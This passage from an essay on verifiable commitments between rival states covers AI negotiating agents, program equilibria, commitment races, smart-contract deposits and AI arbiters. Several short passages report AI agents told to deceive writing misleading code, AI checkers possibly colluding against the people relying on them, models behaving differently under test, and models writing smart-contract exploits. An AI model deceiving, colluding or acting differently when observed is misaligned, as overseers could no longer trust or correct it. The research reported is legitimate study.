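| Developer of both agents | Buyer's average share of the gains | Range across the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba | 70% | 53–91% |

These differences are between particular versions, and an update could change them. Rivals who agree to use identical delegates would still have to check whether the model favours one role, for instance by repeating a mock negotiation with the roles reversed.

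The clearest evidence from real trades comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and let an AI agent buy and sell belongings for them for a week. The agents first interviewed them for less than ten minutes, then bargained without asking for approval. In the version of the market where the trades were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, a mistake he would presumably have caught if the agent had asked him first.

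Anthropic also ran three parallel markets that did not count. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest at the time. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, differences of 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

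People with the weaker agent, Haiku, generally did not notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic calls this a pilot with volunteers who were not representative. A government would examine a treaty more carefully than an employee examines the sale of a bicycle, but it would find it just as hard to know what a better negotiator could have obtained.

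Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Anthropic's experiment. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. In Liang and Xu's simulations, by contrast, the experimental design explained part of the variation in how the two sides split the gains, and 90% of that part came from how patient each agent was instructed to be. Both results make sense if an agent's tone matters less than its targets and its willingness to wait. In that case, a government with a weaker model could make up some of the difference by setting these carefully.

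Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses AI agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of its suppliers. The experiments described here, however, were simulations, discussions among members of the public and a market for used goods. None tested AI mediation between governments, so their success rates can't be applied to diplomacy, where a bad deal may be impossible to undo and each side may try to corrupt the other's agent.

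### A test bed for agents that don't trust each other

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for tests under more hostile conditions. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million for AI agents that can coordinate securely on people's behalf. It funds open-source tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) programme thesis divides an agent's work into four parts. First, the agent turns its user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, which states, for example, what it may disclose. Second, it negotiates a common policy with the other agents. Third, it chooses or designs a protocol to carry out this policy, possibly using cryptography or secure hardware. Finally, it reports back to the user in a form the user can check. The second and third parts will get most of the attention.

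The Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will try to run a successful business, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in their competitors' agents. ARIA plans to score agents on completing their tasks and on keeping to their security policies. An agent that gets an excellent deal by leaking its user's secrets would therefore score badly on security. A test based only on the terms of the deal would not detect the leak.

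The Arena has produced no results yet. ARIA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, according to the programme's funding page, but now expects to open it in early 2027.

*Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early test of part of this idea, in which Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa studied pairs of language-model agents that do not trust each other. The agents negotiated contracts and wrote them as programs on a blockchain, which enforced the terms. Marro says that agents can negotiate in seconds what might take people months or years. He gives no figures for how often the contracts did what both sides intended, or for how well they held up against an agent trying to cheat. His team now wants to extend the method from two agents to groups of up to a thousand.

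## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

A mediator can only propose a deal, and either side may still gain by breaking it. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to pause a risky AI project. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each score more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side is willing to promise to pause if the other does, but the other has to believe the promise. Two such promises can also be circular, since "I will if you will" on both sides allows both to pause or both to continue.

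### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined such promises precisely. Each side submits a computer program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, continue." The texts match, so both pause and score 3. If A submits anything else, B's program continues and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. This works even if the two sides meet only once and no court enforces their promises, provided each can confirm that the published program is the one running, for example through attestation.

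The arrangement is brittle, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one program would cause the other to defect. Two governments would have to agree on every character of the code in advance.

A more flexible program searches for a proof that the other side will pause, and pauses only if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, developed this approach with a program called FairBot. It isn't obvious what FairBot does when it meets a copy of itself, because each copy seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem in logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

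*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies Löb's theorem to FairBot. Let P be the statement that FairBot pauses when it faces its copy. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and pause, so P is true. The formal system can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both copies find the proof and pause.

FairBot has unlimited time to search for a proof, which no real computer has. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with a limit on the length of the proof. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough, and no opponent can exploit them as long as the formal system proves only true statements. Programs no longer need identical code to cooperate, but each has to be simple enough for the other to prove things about it,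 which rules out large neural networks.

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so Caspar Oesterheld's program pauses unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates what the other program does against it and copies that. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average. An opponent that always continues would face a pause 5% of the time and get an average payoff of 1.2, far below the 3 it would get if both paused. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs respond identically to any two opponents that act the same, however their code is written.

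In a 2013 tournament, programs could read their opponents' code, but the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was so unreliable, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

### How much these commitments can achieve

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended the idea from programs to any device that binds a player. Examples include a seller's advertisement that promises to match any competitor's price and a divorce lawyer known to be flexible with flexible opponents and tough with everyone else.

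Their theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of moves. A suitable pair of commitments can stabilize any outcome the two sides could reach together, including a lottery between outcomes, as long as it gives each side at least what it could secure if the other did its worst. This holds even if both sides remain free to make no commitment. Each side's commitment device carries out the agreed plan if the other side has chosen a matching device, and otherwise punishes the other side.

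Commitments that depend on each other must be worded carefully because they can be impossible to satisfy together. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the text of the other's commitment instead of the resulting price. Every permitted advertisement must then specify a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

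The theorem also offers a way to bind the loser of a lottery. In the earlier draw for a prize worth 100, A had a 60% chance of winning but no reason to accept a loss. Suppose each side submits a sealed number from 1 to 10, and the devices award the prize to A if the last digit of the sum is between 0 and 5, and to B otherwise. A wins 60% of the time as long as at least one side picks at random, so neither can rig the draw alone. This only helps if the devices control the prize and the loser can't send its army anyway.

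### "I reveal if you reveal"

The games described so far assume that neither side has private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adds devices that can also disclose private information if certain conditions are met. One example is a war in which a country can't prove its strength without exposing a weak point.

Suppose A and B again dispute a prize of 100, and war costs each side 10. B wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak, and A thinks the two are equally likely. After costs, war is worth 60 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one. As in the earlier case where A did not know B's costs, A does best by risking war. Offering B 60 would avoid war but leave A only 40. Offering 30, which only a weak B accepts, gives A an average of 45.

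A strong B could get an offer of 60 by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also find B's weak point. If an attack on it reduced B's payoff by 15, B would end up with 45, so it keeps the inspectors out.

With conditional disclosure, B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device commits A to leave the weak point alone and to pay B 65 if B is strong and 35 if B is weak. Each kind of B gains 5, and A's average payoff rises from 45 to 50.

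DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can make any efficient outcome stable, meaning any outcome that nobody could improve for one side without hurting the other. The result has several conditions:

- A side may stay silent, but it can't disclose anything false.
- Each side can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the other's device.
- Whatever its private information, each side expects at least as much from the deal as it would get if the other punished it and disclosed nothing.
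- Both sides trust a shared source of random numbers.

If A can't verify B's strength, a weak B will claim to be strong and collect 65 instead of 35. Françoise Forges covers this case in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). Without verification, conditional commitments can support only outcomes in which nobody gains by misreporting, so the whole improvement disappears and the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for mediators applies again.

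Better verification can also make the conditions unnecessary. If B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, perhaps with a zero-knowledge test, a strong B would do so. If A knew that B had this option, it could infer from B's silence that B was weak. This doesn't always work, because some facts are hard to separate. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, warriors are tougher the higher they camp on a mountain, so evidence of their strength also narrows down where they are.

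They also describe programs that could carry out conditional disclosure by simulating each other. As in Oesterheld's method, the programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally. If they do so 1% of the time and no payoff exceeds 100, a program that cheats can gain at most about 2. A program must not be able to tell whether it is being simulated, because otherwise it could behave well in simulations and cheat when the result counts.

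Publishing the code might also let a rival read B's secrets directly from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate modules, or letting copies of two AI agents inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes everything if one tries to leak information. They acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for any of this.

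### Language models with readable strategies

Language models can read and write such programs, which makes it possible to test parts of the theory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when nearly every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

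Newer models would probably score higher, but the researchers tested programs against only the friendliest kind of opponent. A treaty partner needs to know how a program responds to every opponent, including one trying to trick it.

In a second experiment, agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and rewrote them after seeing the opponent's last version. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but did not substantially outscore their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that they relied mainly on what the opponent had done before, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple reciprocal rules.

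Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate which kind of agent would spread, and found that readable code made cooperation possible but not likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a harder game where agents collect coins on a grid, those that tried only to maximize their own score took over.

Rivals may see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information simple programs had about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma, and found more cooperation when the programs had more information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because AI systems meant to check each other could use the same information to collude against the people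 relying on them.

### Threats and hasty commitments

Tools that make promises credible can also make threats credible. In the game at the start, A could submit a program that pauses half the time if B always pauses, and never pauses otherwise. B gets 1.5 if it complies and 1 if it refuses, so it complies, and A gets 4. This is also a program equilibrium. The folk theorems show that fair and extortionate outcomes can both be stable, and they give no reason to expect the fair ones.

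Threats can also exploit private information. In the war example, B could commit to fighting unless it receives 60, even if its army is weak. Without the commitment, A could ignore the threat, since a weak B would rather take anything above 30 than fight. With the commitment, A must choose between giving B 60, which leaves A with 40, and fighting a war worth 35 to A on average. A gives B the 60 and is worse off than it was before B could commit. In Christiano's example, a minority threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half. That threat would also become more dangerous if the minority could prove it had no way to back down.

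Timing makes this worse. In the earlier dispute, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both sides preferred any division giving A between 50 and 70 to fighting. If A commits first to accepting no less than 69, B's best reply is to settle for 31. If B commits first to conceding no more than 51, A's best reply is to accept 51. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and if both make these commitments before seeing the other's terms, the result is a war that wastes 20. AI researchers call this a commitment race.

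A party in a hurry also commits before it understands the situation. Suppose A commits to demanding 69 because it thinks war is worth 30 to B, when the true figure is 40. B prefers war to the remaining 31, and A can't lower its demand even after it learns of its mistake. A few weeks of talks might have produced a deal at 55.

Rivals could reduce the danger by agreeing on a date before which no commitment counts and by exchanging their terms simultaneously. They could also agree on a rule for clashing commitments, such as splitting the bargaining range equally, which would give A 60 here. But a side that expects to win the race has little reason to accept such a rule, and no generally accepted test separates a tough demand from extortion. Automatic punishment is also risky, because a device that retaliates without human approval would treat every false alarm as a violation.

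### What an institution could publish

Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and national constitutions among the "programs" that players might read. A statute is probably the closest thing a state has to readable code. A's parliament could ban training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations for as long as B has an equivalent ban in force and inspectors confirm that B is obeying it. Many treaties already work somewhat like this, taking effect only once enough states have ratified them. But B can't know what A will do just from reading A's statute, because courts have to interpret it, officials may ignore it, and a later parliament can repeal it.

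An attested delegate would follow its instructions more exactly. A could publish a program, prove that it is running on protected hardware, and give it control over something B values, such as the permissions that keep A's chips working. A short program would suit this role better than a language model, because B could test a model's behaviour but not prove it. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Either way, the commitment binds A only to the extent that A cannot unplug the machine.

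A fixed protocol requires less trust. A and B could agree, for example, that whenever one opens a data centre to inspectors, the other must open a similar one within a week or the exchange stops. Each side risks only one site at a time, and officials can follow the rule without reading code. This rule resembles the simple reciprocal rules that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents settled on. The protocol is least useful for secrets that can't be divided into small pieces, such as a single weak point.

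All three differ from the programs in the theory, which run immediately after the other side has read them. A government can rewrite its rules years later, when its position has improved. A long notice period before either side may withdraw would give B time to respond if A's power grew only after it resumed training, but it would not help if A had already become much stronger by the time it gave notice.

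## Smart contracts and what they can enforce

A published program binds A only if it controls something A badly wants to keep. The simplest example is money, which a smart contract can hold on a shared ledger and release by fixed rules. The ledger is usually a blockchain, a record copied across many computers. They add an entry only when enough of them agree on it, so no single computer can alter the record or stop the program.

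Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, proposed smart contracts in the 1990s. His standard example, in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, is the vending machine. It takes coins and hands over a drink, and neither the buyer nor the seller has to trust the other. A thief can still break it open, so Szabo says it should hold less money than it costs to break in.

### Tracing a deposit

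Suppose A and B have agreed on the limit on AI training described earlier, and each backs its promise with a deposit. A's side of the contract works like this:

1. Both governments check the code on the ledger. A then transfers its deposit in digital dollars to the contract and can no longer withdraw it.
2. The code names five inspectors who will report whether A complied. They are the contract's oracle, its source of information about the outside world.
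3. After a year, if three inspectors sign a statement that A complied, the code returns the money. If three sign a statement that A cheated, A forfeits it.
4. If neither statement has three signatures by the deadline, a fallback rule applies.

The fallback rule needs as much care as the rest. If it refunds the money, A gains by obstructing the inspectors until the deadline, and if it takes the money, B does.

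### How large the deposit has to be

Cankaya's rule for deterring cheats also sets the size of the deposit. If *G* is what A gains by cheating, *p* the chance that the inspectors catch it, and *D* the deposit, the rule requires

*D* > *G*/*p*.

If a secret training run is worth $50 million to A and the inspectors have a 25% chance of catching it, the deposit must exceed $200 million to deter it. This assumes A keeps its gain even if caught, which seems right for training, since A can't unlearn what it found out. If getting caught also wiped out the gain, the deposit would only have to exceed $150 million.

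Inspectors can also accuse an honest party by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, A loses an average of *qD* even when honest, and the condition becomes *D* > *G*/(*p* − *q*). The table uses the same gain of $50 million.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit needed with no false accusations | Deposit needed if 5% of honest years end in a false accusation | Average yearly loss to an honest party in that case |
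|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | $1,000 million | $50 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $111 million | $5.6 million |
| 87.5% | $57 million | $61 million | $3 million |

The last row uses the detection rate from the earlier example of three independent layers of verification. A deposit large enough to deter violations is affordable only if inspection is good. Szabo makes a similar point about fines. In theory a company could check its contracts less often and punish violations more severely, but he warns that this fails when people have imperfect information. If A thinks its chance of getting caught is 10% when it is really 25%, a deposit of $250 million won't deter A.

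Deposits also become impractical when the prize is very large. If A expects a secret run to bring a lead worth $1 trillion and the chance of detection is 25%, deterring A would take a deposit of $4 trillion, more than any country's foreign-exchange reserves.

### Evidence from outside the ledger

The ledger can show that A paid its deposit but not whether A trained a banned model. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, calls this the fundamental smart contract challenge. In his model, one party saves *c* by breaking its promise, and the other challenges it with probability *p*. A party that has kept its promise can then prove it at a cost of *z*, while one that has broken it pays a penalty *d*. Keeping the promise pays only if

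*c* < *p*(*d* − *z*).

If breaking the promise saves 10, the penalty is 50 and proof costs 10, the other side has to challenge at least 25% of the time. If proof costs 30, that minimum rises to 50%. If proof costs more than 50, an honest party would rather pay the penalty than prove it kept the promise, and the contract is useless. Gans argues that a blockchain can reduce the parties' cost of seeing what has happened, but does not by itself reduce the cost of proving it to an outsider.

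Whoever holds the evidence must also be willing to submit it. A won't hand over a document that costs it $250 million, so a contract that penalises A only on proof of guilt may never do so. A better design makes A prove its compliance to get its money back. This could work for declared data centres, where A could feed the oracle evidence from network taps and re-run training segments, but not for hidden ones, because no document proves that a secret site doesn't exist.

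Someone could also bribe the oracle. With $250 million at stake, A could offer three of the five inspectors $80 million each and still gain $10 million. Some contracts settle disputes by a vote among the holders of a digital token, but these votes have the same weakness. If the tokens are worth $100 million in total, A can buy a majority for a little over $50 million, assuming its purchases don't push up the price.

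Even without bribery, voters may have to settle a question the contract left vague. In 2025, users of Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on smart contracts, bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The token holders who rule on disputed bets decided that he had not worn one. The code then paid out as written, but the losing side had good reason to feel cheated.

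### Disputes in which both sides know the truth

Sometimes both parties know what happened but outsiders don't. Gans shows how deposits can then make both parties tell the truth, using a mechanism economists developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

Suppose a company in B orders a device from a company in A for $15 million. It is worth $30 million to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A working device costs $10 million to make and a defective one $5 million. No court can tell the two apart. With slightly different numbers from Gans's, the contract could set these rules:

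- If the buyer says the device works, the seller gets the $15 million.
- If the buyer says it is defective, the seller can take it back and pay $6 million in compensation, or challenge the claim.
- If the seller challenges, the buyer immediately pays the seller $8 million. The buyer then either keeps the device for a reduced price of $10 million or returns it for $6 million in compensation. If the buyer returns it, the seller also pays a fine of $16 million to a third party.

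If a buyer falsely complains about a working device, the seller will challenge the complaint. The buyer's best choice is then to keep the device, at a total cost of $18 million instead of the $15 million it would have paid without lying. If the seller challenges an honest complaint, the buyer will return the device, and the seller will lose $14 million instead of the $6 million it would have paid by accepting the complaint. Since neither side gains by lying, the seller does best to ship a working device.

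The ledger is useful here because both sides have to put up the money for the fines in advance. A party could lose money through a simple mistake. Gans cites laboratory experiments in which people feared this, although the version closest to his own performed well.

Rivals could use such rules for anything one side delivers to the other, such as equipment, data or access to a site. The rules would not help B find a secret training run, because B doesn't know whether there is one.

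### Penalties that nobody can cancel

A salmon company once hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season plus two cents a fish. After the company took them to Alaska, they refused to work unless it doubled the $50, and it agreed. A lower court upheld the new terms, but an appeals court struck them down in 1902. Economists call this hold-up. One side spends money on something that is valuable only if the deal continues, and the other side then demands better terms.

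States face a similar danger. If B closes a chip factory in return for access to A's AI models, A can demand more once the factory is closed. This is a version of Fearon's problem, in which the deal itself shifts the balance of power.

Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, propose an automatic fine on a party (A) that reopens a deal with another (B). With an ordinary contract, courts often refuse to enforce fines larger than the actual damage, and the parties can agree to drop them. They argue that neither can happen on a blockchain. The fine has to go to outsiders, because if B received it, B would gain by provoking or inventing a violation. Their code would send the money to random accounts and publish the keys, so anyone could take it. If a court ordered B to compensate A, the code could increase A's fine by the same amount.

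The parties could still make a new deal outside the ledger. To prevent this, Holden and Malani would give the code access to the parties' messages and other accounts, though they acknowledge that the code would miss in-person conversations. Two companies might accept this, but no government would let a program read all its diplomatic correspondence.

A fine that nobody can cancel also blocks justified changes to an agreement. The salmon company's fishermen may have had a real complaint about their nets, and a later historian of the case found evidence on both sides. Holden and Malani therefore recommend a complete ban on renegotiation only if the parties expect hold-up to harm them more than inflexibility. For an agreement on AI, inflexibility looks like the greater danger, because a sensible limit may be out of date within a year or two.

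### Events that the code does not cover

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what happens in every possible situation. Szabo thought most contract disputes involve an event that the parties did not foresee or specify, so he did not expect code to eliminate disputes.

In an example from Holden and Malani, a supplier must deliver a part on Friday or pay $150, but a hurricane destroys its factory on Tuesday. A court might excuse the supplier, but a smart contract with no clause about hurricanes would still collect the $150. Holden and Malani consider this an advantage in one respect, because the parties can test the code in advance and know exactly what it will do, whereas they can only guess what a judge will decide.

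But testing helps only with situations someone thinks to test. Suppose a contract takes A's deposit if the network taps stop reporting for 48 hours, and a flood cuts the power for three days. A and B could add an exception for floods, but then someone would have to decide whether there was a flood and whether A could have restored power sooner.

Companies have tried to automate such decisions before. *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2020) compares smart contracts with electronic data interchange, a system from the 1970s that let companies' computers exchange orders and invoices. Commentators expected it to replace paper contracts, but it gave human decision-makers more power instead. Levy (2017) objects in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* that smart contracts rest on a narrow idea of what law does. According to a review in Jotwell, Gregory Klass argues that a smart contract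 inside a legal relationship still needs interpretation.

### Who can rewrite the ledger

The best-known failure of a smart contract began in April 2016, when an investment fund called The DAO started selling shares on the Ethereum blockchain. More than 18,000 people put in about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund had no staff and ran entirely on code.

The code let investors withdraw their money, but it sent the money before reducing the investor's recorded balance. An attacker with a balance of 100 ether could write a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as it received the 100. The recorded balance was still 100, so the code paid again, and the program could repeat this many times. In June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, worth more than $50 million at the time.

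The attacker had only made requests that the code allowed. If the code was the whole agreement, the money was arguably the attacker's to keep. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed, and in July they switched to a new version of the ledger that returned the money to the investors. A minority kept the old version running, and it still exists as Ethereum Classic.

Holden and Malani argue that a court can't reverse a transaction unless it controls most of a blockchain's computing power or tokens. The DAO case shows that a large enough group of users can reverse one. Someone with enough money can sometimes buy control. In 2022 one member of a smaller fund, Build Finance, gathered enough votes to take it over, then issued more than a billion new tokens and sold off its assets.

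Rival states would therefore have to choose their ledger carefully. A public ledger depends on thousands of strangers, some of whom live under A's or B's laws and would have to obey that state's orders. If A and B instead each ran half the computers on a private ledger, either could stop it. They could give neutral countries a share of the computers, but those countries would then do much the same job as an ordinary trustee.

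Szabo did not design smart contracts to withstand attackers willing to sacrifice substantial resources, such as a foreign military. He listed them as a special and difficult category, and set them aside because they rarely threaten ordinary contracts.

### Collateral that is not on the ledger

A smart contract can control a deposit only if the deposit is on the ledger, and most of what states value is not on the ledger. Even digital dollars are usually a claim on a company that keeps real dollars in a bank and can freeze the tokens. Three other kinds of collateral might matter more to a rival.

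Governments keep large foreign reserves in other countries' banks. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, so collateral on this scale exists. A smart contract could send a bank instructions to freeze or release such money, but the bank would follow them only if its own government allowed it. The freeze also didn't end the war. A state that has already lost money has little reason to change course unless it can get the money back, so a contract should return part of the deposit when a violation stops.

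**Chips that need a licence.** Szabo described a car, bought on credit, whose lock hands control to the bank if the owner stops paying. A and B could apply this idea to the AI chips described earlier, which slow down unless they regularly receive permission to run. If the oracle reported a violation, the code would stop issuing permissions. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, shutting down 100,000 chips for a week would cost A about $34 million, and the penalty would fall on the activity that the agreement limits. Szabo added that the lock shouldn't disable the car while it is travelling at 75 miles an hour. Similarly, the code would need to exempt chips used by hospitals and power grids, and A might then move its banned work to those chips. A can also try to remove the lock, because the chips are in its own buildings.

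Country A could encrypt the weights of a leading model and divide the key among five holders, any three of whom could unlock it. If A cheated, the holders would give the model to country B. This resembles an exchange of hostages. B would first need proof that the encrypted file contained the real model. The model would also lose value quickly as newer ones appeared, so A would have to replace it every few months. Splitting the key is less useful for stopping A from running a model, since A may have kept another copy. If the model is dangerous, giving it to a second country could also add to the risk that a safety agreement is meant to reduce.

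Of these, licensed chips seem the most promising because they don't depend on a bank or a foreign government. But they require tamper-resistant hardware that engineers have yet to perfect.

### Blockchains in place of a world government

States have no world government to enforce their agreements. *Fully-automated liberalism?* (Reinsberg, 2020) explores whether blockchains could help them cooperate anyway. Reinsberg's working paper *Blockchain Technology and International Relations* explains the basic idea, which is to replace a central enforcer with agreement among many computers.

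Smart contracts work best for simple payments. Suppose A promises B $10 million for every year that a forest remains standing, and both accept a public satellite survey as the oracle. If A puts ten years of payments into the contract, B no longer has to worry that a new government in A will stop paying. All the money A owes is on the ledger, and neither side can easily fake the survey. The benefit is modest even here, because, as Gans points out, a contract that relies on a trusted third party to confirm events saves little compared with ordinary escrow, where a bank or agent holds the money.

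An arms agreement is much harder to enforce with a smart contract. The ledger can't stop A from training a model, and the inspectors who serve as its oracle are the same ones an ordinary treaty would need. A $250 million deposit also puts a price on cheating. A can break the agreement whenever doing so is worth more than that, and may feel that forfeiting the deposit settles its debt.

*Smart treaties* (2025) examines how states would implement such contracts and concludes that the potential for binding agreements is far more limited than Reinsberg and others have suggested. That seems right for agreements about what states do rather than what they pay. A deposit could still strengthen an arms agreement that already has good inspectors, if the states were willing to be bound.

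### AI arbiters

Many of these problems arise because code can't interpret a vague promise. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is easy to program but soon goes out of date. "No dangerous models" is closer to what A and B want, but somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous. Human arbitrators can do this, though they are slow and expensive. AI systems might do it cheaply enough for A and B to write the contract in terms of its purpose.

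Forethought describes a process in which an AI arbiter could read the contract before the parties sign, point out unclear terms and ask both sides to confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arises, the arbiter collects documents and interviews each party in private. It then simulates a debate between reasonable views of the case and publishes a decision with reasons. An escrow contract carries out the decision automatically, with a small extra penalty for a party that very probably submitted false evidence. Either side can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review, or a larger one for human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

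In Gans's model, a cheap arbiter lowers *z*, the cost of proving that one has kept a promise. If *z* falls from 30 to 1 in the earlier example, the other side can challenge 20% of the time instead of 50% and still deter cheating. Gans suggests that machine learning could make an automated court cheap enough to check every obligation, not just the disputed ones.

Companies have begun to test the idea on easy cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. These cases are easy because courts back the decisions and less money is at stake than in a treaty.

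Forethought lists three unsolved technical problems. AI systems may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, they cannot yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can verify that they are as neutral as the full version would require. Forethought suggests starting with low-stakes disputes that take place entirely online, or running an AI arbiter alongside a human one and comparing their decisions. The second problem is the most serious for rivals. An AI arbiter could probably interpret "dangerous model" sensibly, but it would be no better than the five inspectors at finding out whether A had secretly trained one.

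### AI agents that find flaws in the code

AI also makes smart contracts easier to rob. A contract's code and the amount of money it holds are usually public. In December 2025 Anthropic published a benchmark of about 400 contracts that attackers had exploited in the previous few years. Between them, ten AI models wrote attacks that worked in simulation on about half. These included some contracts that attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating attacks from that data. Newer models are probably better at this.

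A treaty deposit would be an attractive target for thieves. In 2021 thieves took more than $610 million from Poly Network, a service that moves assets between blockchains, although they returned all of it within about two weeks. Even if B didn't want the money, it might secretly empty the contract and make it look like an ordinary theft. A would then lose its deposit, and neither side would have any collateral left.

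A and B can run the same AI tools on the code before they deposit anything, and fix any flaws they find. But a contract that lasts ten years will face attackers with AI models that don't exist when the parties sign it. To fix a flaw discovered later, somebody must have the power to change the code, and that person could also change the terms. A and B could require both governments to approve any change, but then either could block an urgent repair that protects the other's money.

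A and B can reduce the danger by keeping the program very short. It might only hold the deposit, count the inspectors' signatures and wait 30 days before paying out, so that both sides have time to spot a forged signature. Programmers can prove mathematically that such a small program follows its specification. The inspectors would then handle almost everything difficult about the agreement, so A and B would have to choose and protect them as carefully as they would under any other treaty.

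## What keeps states and firms from adopting these tools

States have had capable inspectors for a century but have rarely let them in. Better tools will lead to more agreements only if they remove the reasons states refuse inspection.

### How much openness a deal can bear

Coe and Vaynman model a negotiation in which A might arm in secret and B wants to check. A keeps its word if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

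Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that B detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most that B can offer A for complying, *G* is how much better off A would be with the new weapons than under B's punishment, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward A risks losing, and the right side is what A can expect to gain.

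Suppose λ is 0.2, δ is 0.9, *S* is 60, *G* is 200 and *k* is 5. Cheating then has an expected gain of 31, and B needs at least a 47% chance of detecting it. B needs no inspectors if satellites and spies can provide that chance. Otherwise A has to open some of its bases, and B may learn enough to gain by attacking, which is the trade-off described earlier. If B must see 30 bases to reach 47%, but would rather attack once it has seen 20, no agreement is possible.

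Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gave B no military advantage, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring would not have to be perfect. The tools described so far could therefore help, because a check that reveals only whether A complied would remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman say the same of a trusted third party, but they add that a state may doubt its impartiality or fear that the rival has infiltrated it. A state could have the same doubts about a sealed computer.

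### Whether discreet checks would have saved past talks

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In each period, inspections put a different kind of secret at risk.

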